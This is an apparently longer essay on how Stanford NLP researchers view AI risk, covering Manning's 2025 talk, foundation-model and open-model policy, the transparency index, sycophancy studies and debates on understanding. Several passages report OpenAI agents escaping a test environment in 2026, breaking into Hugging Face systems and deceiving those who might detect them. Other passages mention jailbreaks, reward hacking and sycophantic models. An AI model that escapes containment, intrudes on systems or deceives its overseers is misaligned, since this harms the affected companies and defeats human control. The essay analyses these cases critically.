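Manning gave his fullest account of AI risk in Singapore on 23 April 2025, at a workshop on the safety of large models. Stanford Linguistics' *Manning in Singapore* (2025) lists his talk as "Large Model Safety: The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear". The details below come from an attendee's notes, so the wording may not be his. His example of cavalier building was a speech in Paris by JD Vance, the US vice-president, who promised that the American government would not hold AI back. His example of paralysing fear was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humanity could lose control of AI by the end of 2027 and AI systems eventually release a bioweapon.

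He sorted the risks into three groups, starting with those that safeguards in the model can reduce. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding new jailbreaks, and attackers can combine known tricks in a practically unlimited number of ways. He doubted that anyone would ever make a model completely safe in this sense. He didn't think that mattered much, provided ordinary users rarely saw harmful material, and he preferred to control harm downstream, where people act on a model's output. This approach is reasonable for offensive text but less reassuring for instructions that would help someone build a weapon, because one determined user is enough to cause the harm.

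Social and economic instability worried him more, and he thought researchers discussed it too little. As AI gets cheaper, companies can use it in place of workers, and more of their income goes to the owners of capital. Manning connected this to the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth becomes more concentrated when the rate of return on capital, *r*, exceeds the economy's growth rate, *g*. If owners reinvest everything they earn, their wealth relative to the size of the economy grows over *t* years by a factor of

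((1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

With a return of 5% and growth of 2%, that factor is about 2.4 after 30 years. If AI raised the return to 7% and growth stayed the same, it would be about 4.2. Manning feared that the result would be mass unemployment, populist uprisings and violence before people found new kinds of work.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about growth, because AI could raise *g* as well. In his February slides, Manning cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could add 7% to global GDP over ten years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. The return on capital would have to rise by more than that for the gap to widen. Owners also spend some of their returns and pay tax on them. So the argument identifies a danger that policy could reduce, but doesn't establish how large it is. Manning had been more cautious two months earlier, when he noted that people had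 been predicting mass job losses for hundreds of years.

He called the remaining group "science fiction" or existential risks. He thought *AI 2027* repeated old science-fiction themes. He also thought technology executives were deluding themselves about how far AI had come, often because they mistook benchmark scores for real-world effects. He forecast no singularity in this decade or the next, and thought one might never come. If one did, he expected it to unfold over decades.

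The comparison with fiction is a weak argument, because a prediction can be right even if novelists made it earlier. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* offers a better argument for a similar forecast. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them, which happen at different speeds. Businesses may take decades to reorganise around even a sudden laboratory advance.

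### The forecast after 2026

Manning made his forecast in April 2025 and doesn't appear to have revised it publicly. Progress since then has been very fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and METR reported that month that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

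AI has also proved famous conjectures in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, accepted the proof in November. It solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians chose in 2000 as some of the hardest in their field.

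This evidence seriously weakens one item on Manning's 2025 list, because AI no longer lacks deliberate reasoning about new problems, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The evidence also makes his expectation of slow, steady change harder to defend, since the next decade runs to the end of the 2030s and leaves time for many more doublings. His warning about jobs and inequality looks stronger, if anything, because AI that can do more of a worker's job is a better substitute for the worker.

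It doesn't refute the forecast itself. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and a mathematical proof doesn't require anyone to reorganise a hospital or build a robot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has nevertheless declared that the singularity has begun, according to *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), the September episode of Bender's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. If "singularity" means change too fast for people to predict or control, his claim is premature, because METR can still fit a steady trend to the progress it measures, and people still decide what to train and where to use it.

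Capability scores don't measure whether they can keep that control. In his February 2025 slides, Manning argued that humanity had plenty of experience controlling things more powerful than any individual, such as corporations and nation states. He contrasted AI with what he called the real risks to humanity, including climate change and pandemics, which he expected AI to help solve. But corporations and states consist of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or go to prison, and an AI system has none of these built-in checks. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned in 2014, in a passage quoted by Brookings, that AI's long-term impact depends on "whether it can be controlled at all".

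That worry became more concrete in 2026, when OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents worked together and took steps to deceive the people who might detect them, according to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist outside the NLP group, said that the apparent deception, combined with how little researchers understand these models, gave "genuine cause for concern". The break-in fell far short of an existential catastrophe, but Manning's comparison with corporations offers little help in preventing another break-in.

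### Critics on both sides

Some senior researchers at the companies building the most advanced models now take the risk of extinction seriously. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Fortune (2026) reported that he also said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. Researchers still disagree. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, putting the probability of AGI at zero.

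Hubinger's number is a personal judgement, and nobody has a tested method for estimating such a probability. His statement about the missing plan is more useful evidence because it concerns work he knows first-hand. It also directly challenges the belief that the risks can be mitigated. Anyone who believes this of superintelligent systems needs to explain how, and Manning's safeguards and downstream controls are meant for models that people misuse rather than models that resist control.

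Bender criticises him from the opposite direction, agreeing that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about but going further. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender (2023) wanted regulators to study the harm AI already does instead of what she called "glorified press releases about existential risks". In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that AGI has no precise meaning and that its vagueness helps technology companies attract investment and avoid accountability. They are right about the definition, but a system can be dangerous whether or not it counts as AGI, and the Hugging Face break-in would have been just as serious if nobody had ever used the term.

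Bender and Manning disagree more deeply about what researchers should build. On the 2022 panel, she complained of "too much effort trying to create autonomous machines" and too little on useful tools. Manning saw no way to stop the technology and no good reason to try. In her account of the debate, Weil observes that he had a financial interest in the answer through his venture capital firm, while Bender had none, which made it easier for her to urge caution. That interest is a good reason to scrutinize his claim that slowing down would be futile, since his firm gains if investors and governments believe it. It explains his other views less well, because an investor in AI startups has little to gain from calling for laws or warning that the returns on AI could lead to violence.

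## What the other faculty say about language models and risk

In their published work on risk, Manning's colleagues have concentrated on systems people already use. Liang has the most developed policy position among them, which starts with the 2021 report on foundation models.

### Liang and the foundation models report

More than 100 Stanford researchers, including Liang, Manning, Jurafsky, Potts and Hashimoto, wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They organised it around two properties. Emergence means that a model's abilities arise from training instead of deliberate design, so its developders don't know everything it can do. Homogenisation means that many applications depend on the same few models. Their central worry is the combination of the two, because "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models"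 and nobody knows what all the flaws are.

Suppose five employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all five employers reject one good applicant in 100,000. If all five products share the same flaw, they all reject the same one in ten. The average error rate is 10% in both cases, but far more people are rejected by every employer in the second.

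Bommasani, Jurafsky, Liang and two colleagues tested this idea in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). When decision-makers trained their systems on the same data, the same people reliably suffered the errors. When the systems shared a foundation model, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how the researchers had adapted it. So the original warning was reasonable, but its claim about "all adapted models" was too strong. Liang has also expressed the concern himself in Tech Monitor's *Foundation models may be future of AI. They're also deeply flawed*, where he describes the number of applications built on GPT-3 as a worrying trend.

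Four other contributors wrote the chapter on AI safety. None of them is core faculty, so the chapter is weak evidence of what any of the core faculty believed. They thought the models of 2021 might be far from posing a catastrophic risk, but they described two ways later ones could. If several critical systems relied on one model, a single weakness could make them all fail at once. An institution might also use a powerful model to maximise something easy to measure, such as profit, and harm human welfare in the process. They added that training many agents together in a rich simulation could encourage deception. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did coordinate and deceive, but that doesn't establish that this kind of training caused it.

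In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, awarded about $1.3 million for Liang's research on AI safety and alignment. The grant shows that he thought the problems were worth studying, but not how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

#### The criticism

Much of the early criticism was about the name "foundation models". The computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik called language models "castles in the air" because they had no experience of seeing or acting in the physical world. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, accepted that they were useful but thought universities should explore many approaches instead of following the technology companies into one. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, objected that a foundation must be reliable for people to build on it, and these models weren't. For example, when GPT-3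 was given a story about someone drinking cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it, it wrote that the drinker was dead. Marcus and Davis also accused the Stanford researchers of assuming that such problems would somehow get solved.

In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang (2021) replied that they had chosen "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished and can be shaky. They had rejected "foundational", which would have implied that the models supplied the basic principles of AI. They agreed with Malik that grounding, the connection between symbols and the world, is important, but pointed out that some foundation models already learned from images and video. They also called the technology's current path "not inevitable" and said they wanted better data practices and less power for large companies.

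Some of the criticism is now out of date. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use a database, but models now prove difficult theorems and routinely use outside software. Their complaint about reliability holds up better, since more capable models can still fail unexpectedly. Both sides had a point about the name "foundation model". Bommasani and Liang defined it modestly, but most people who hear the term never read the definition, and to them it sounds like an endorsement.

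### Liang's case for open models

In 2022 Liang, Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich proposed a review board to help developers decide who should get access to a new model, and when. Liang has since argued more firmly for openness. He co-wrote a submission to the American government, published by Stanford HAI in 2023, that called for public evaluations, monitoring of the AI supply chain and research on guardrails for open models. He also co-wrote a December 2023 brief on governing open models, which appears on Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* page.

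*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani, Liang and others, made the central argument, which is that an open model should be judged by its marginal risk. This is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An assessor first specifies the threat, such as a phishing campaign, then establishes how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that the open model makes the threat worse, asks how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties.

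It is useful to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. A chatbot's dangerous answer about a virus matters much less if the same information is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and his co-authors found that most existing studies were too incomplete to establish the marginal risk for threats including biological weapons and cyberattacks. They did consider some harms proven, such as open image generators making it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people.

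The main objection to open models is that nobody can recall their weights after release. A company can fix a closed model or suspend a dangerous user, but people who have downloaded an open one can keep the old version and train away its safeguards. The 2024 authors acknowledged this, but replied that permanence alone doesn't show how much harm a model adds, and that society can often strengthen defences at the later steps needed to cause harm. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

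That reply works best when the likely harm is moderate and the defences can catch up. It works less well when one success could be catastrophic, because the evidence may arrive after the release. The test also compares each new model with those already available, so ten releases that each add a small risk can all pass while the total risk grows considerably. A regulator would need to limit the total as well.

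The evidence has also changed since 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which Liang co-wrote, notes in its background discussion that several companies had needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before release. If a closed model is acceptable only because of its safeguards, an open model with the same abilities has a substantial marginal risk. Liang's test can therefore justify keeping some models closed, even though he usually argues for openness.

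#### Outside evaluators and Marin

Liang also wants researchers to be able to test models that companies keep closed. Many companies' terms of service forbid the kinds of attacks safety researchers need to try, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues, including Liang and Yang, asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) presents a similar proposal to policymakers. The protection would remove a real obstacle with little downside, but it wouldn't oblige companies to fix what researchers found.

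The developers of Marin, the open project he co-founded, release their code, data and experiments as they work, including failed ones, as well as the model weights. Outsiders can therefore trace a flaw in a model to a decision about its training, which they can't do with weights alone. In May 2025 the developers announced that their first model, with 8 billion parameters, had beaten the comparable Llama 3.1 base model on 14 of 19 standard tests. The project is a good demonstration of open research, but a model this small is weak evidence about whether the most powerful ones could be developed safely in the same way. Liang also has a commercial interest in the answer through his stake in Together AI.

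### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, Liang and his colleagues have measured companies' openness with an index of 100 indicators. A company earns one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough information. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources behind a model, such as its data, computing power and energy use. The rest cover the model itself and what happens after release. The researchers ask each company to submit a report, search for public information if it doesn't, and let companies respond before finalizing the scores.

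Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on a transparency index in December 2025. The average was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta, which led the index in 2023, fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and Mistral fell from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

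The average fell partly because the researchers rewrote many indicators for 2025 and made several harder to satisfy, so the two years' averages aren't directly comparable. But some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

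The results complicate Liang's case for open models. Two open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the mean for all companies. Anyone can download these three companies' models, but the public knows little about how the companies made them. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company could score well by describing a dangerous model thoroughly. The index is useful because it shows regulators which information companies won't volunteer. For example, no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model.

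### A shared position on evidence

Three of the core faculty, Choi, Jurafsky and Liang, wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* with 17 others, published in *Science* in July 2025. They argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should also produce more evidence. They said governments could encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about safety, protect outside evaluators and track harm once a product is in use.

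Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that demands for evidence can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies used this tactic for decades, and AI companies control much of the relevant information. The *Science* proposals largely avoid this criticism because they would make some of that information public. They are less helpful for a catastrophe that has never happened, since monitoring can't provide data on it. Governments would still have to decide how much precaution a plausible but unobserved danger deserves. The three professors' signatures don't show how likely any of them thinks such a danger is.

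### Jurafsky on sycophancy

Jurafsky's work on risk is mostly about how models treat people. He helped write the 2021 report's chapter on inequity, which distinguishes bias inside a foundation model from the harm someone suffers when a product uses that model. In 2024 he, Valentin Hofmann and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English than to speakers of standard English, even though the prompts never mentioned race.

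His best-known recent studies, led by his doctoral student Myra Cheng, concern sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. One test used Reddit posts in which people had asked a forum whether they were in the wrong and the forum had decided that they were. The models still sided with the poster about half the time.

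They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test whether this affected users. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. According to the 2025 preprint, those who got the sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still trusted the sycophantic models more and preferred to use them again.

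Because participants were randomly assigned, the study is good evidence that flattery changes what people intend to do, at least briefly. It didn't follow participants to see whether they apologised, or test whether months of such advice would have a larger effect. Jurafsky told Stanford's news service that sycophancy is a safety issue and "needs regulation and oversight". The results support the case for some outside pressure, because a company that removed the flattery might lose users. They don't show which rule would work, and a regulator would have to distinguish flattery from ordinary tact.

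### Yang on workers and agents

Yang studies what people want from AI as well as what it can do. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao, Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from their own jobs. Workers rated how much they wanted an AI agent to take over each task, after considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they might lose their job. A separate group of 52 AI experts judged whether current systems could do each task.

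Workers favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks, most often because they wanted more time for other work. But they usually wanted to stay involved, and in 47 of the occupations they most often chose an equal partnership between person and machine. The researchers also matched the tasks to startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and 41% of the matches were to tasks that workers didn't want automated or that had low demand and low feasibility.

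The survey shows where workers would welcome automation, but employers usually decide where it happens. A worker who prefers to work in partnership with an agent can't insist on it if the agent alone is cheaper. The study usefully complements Manning's warning about jobs and inequality by measuring preferences that his argument leaves out. The experts' ratings date from early 2025 and are now too low for many tasks.

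Yang also commented on the risks of AI agents in a September 2026 Stanford HAI discussion about whether AI can be slowed down. She said researchers already knew about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut to meet its objective without doing what people intended. She was struck by the scale and length of the coordination in the Hugging Face break-in, which revealed how little researchers understand about the incentives behind collective behaviour. Her remarks imply that testing one agent at a time is insufficient, but they aren't a forecast of catastrophe.

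Her preferred remedy is to change how developers design AI. In the December 2025 predictions that Lynch collected, she mentioned people's growing use of chatbots for companionship and mental health, as well as AI's effect on critical thinking. She wanted developers to aim to strengthen human abilities from the start instead of leaving this as a "post-hoc alignment problem".

### Choi on common sense

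Choi made her best-known argument in an April 2023 TED talk, "Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid". GPT-4 could pass a bar exam, but when she told it that five pieces of clothing took five hours to dry in the sun and asked how long 30 would take, it answered 30 hours, as if the clothes had to dry one at a time. She doubted that larger models would solve this, and compared the effort to trying to reach the moon by making the world's tallest building taller one inch at a time.

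She connected the problem to catastrophic risk through Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that kills people to make more paper clips. She said a rule against killing people wouldn't be enough, because the AI might then destroy all the trees. No one can write down every such rule, so a safe system needs a common-sense grasp of what people value. This is a good argument against relying on a list of prohibitions, but a system can know what people value without acting on it. Current models can explain why deception is wrong, and OpenAI's agents still deceived people.

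Her research at the time was consistent with this view. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri, Choi and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time but four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. They concluded that such models often match patterns from their training instead of working through a problem step by step.

She has since revised part of this view. In 2025 she co-wrote *ProRL*, which reported that prolonged reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) let a small model solve problems that the original model failed on every attempt. But in the abstract for her NeurIPS keynote that December, she still described leading models as having "jagged intelligence" and doubted that scaling alone would be sustainable or robust. Her old examples no longer apply to the best models, so her claim now depends on whether new failures keep appearing.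 Such failures could matter a great deal for safety, because people tend to trust a system that usually performs very well.

Choi also worries about who controls AI. In September 2025, she told the United Nations Security Council that too few companies and countries were shaping its development, and called for smaller models that more people could build and use. Her position is close to Liang's on openness, and it raises the same problem if small models eventually gain dangerous abilities.

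### Potts on understanding

In October 2020 Potts published an essay on whether language models could come to understand language. He had looked for a convincing argument that they never could and hadn't found one. His conclusion was about what is possible in principle, and he didn't claim that GPT-3 understood anything.

He and five colleagues developed the argument in the philosophy chapter of the 2021 report. They distinguished what understanding is from how anyone could detect it, and outlined three views of what it is. Internalists require the system to have the right internal representations. Referentialists require it to know what would make a sentence true. Pragmatists hold that understanding is just using language in the right way. Only a pragmatist could settle whether a model understands with a behavioural test, while internalists and referentialists would also want to examine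 the model's internal workings.

Potts and his co-authors answered Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment by changing what travels through the cable the octopus taps. If it also received images, sound and sensor readings, it might learn to associate the word "bear" with traces of actual bears. It could still lack enough data, but that would be a practical obstacle. They therefore said that scepticism about future models might be "premature", but left open whether prediction alone would be sufficient. Their argument leaves Bender and Koller's claim about text-only training largely unchallenged.

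Potts has since investigated understanding mainly by looking inside models. With Atticus Geiger and others, he helped develop a test called an interchange intervention. Suppose a model adds 1 + 2 + 3, and researchers suspect that it first stores the sum of 1 and 2. They run it again on 4 + 5 + 6, copy the part that should hold 9 into the first calculation, and check whether the answer changes from 6 to 12. If such swaps consistently change the answer as predicted, the model probably uses that intermediate sum. The method can reveal how a model reaches an answer, which is what an internalist wants to know, but it can't show by itself that the model's symbols refer to anything in the world.

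He and Julie Kallini also challenged Noam Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), they and three colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on versions with unnatural changes, such as scrambled word order. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. This result undermines one argument for dismissing language models as evidence about human language, though it doesn't establish that the models understand language.

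In the 2021 chapter, Potts and his co-authors also suggested that a system might need to understand language before people could trust what it writes. They added that understanding doesn't make a system trustworthy, because people also use language to deceive. A model that understood its users better could be more useful and also better at manipulating them.

### Hashimoto and Lam

Hashimoto, Liang and their students discussed the risks of releasing a model when they published Alpaca in March 2023. They acknowledged that such a cheap training method could help people build harmful models, but argued that it would also help researchers study the problem and prompt others to improve defences. They soon took down the public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but left the code and data available.

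Lam has worked on a more immediate problem, chatbots that make things up. With Sina Semnani and others, she built WikiChat (2023), a chatbot that checks a language model's statements against Wikipedia before replying. In conversations with people about recent topics, 97.9% of its factual claims were correct. She has also warned that a few companies could control virtual assistants and the personal data they collect, and has developed an open alternative. Neither Hashimoto nor Lam states or implies a position on AGI or extinction in this work.
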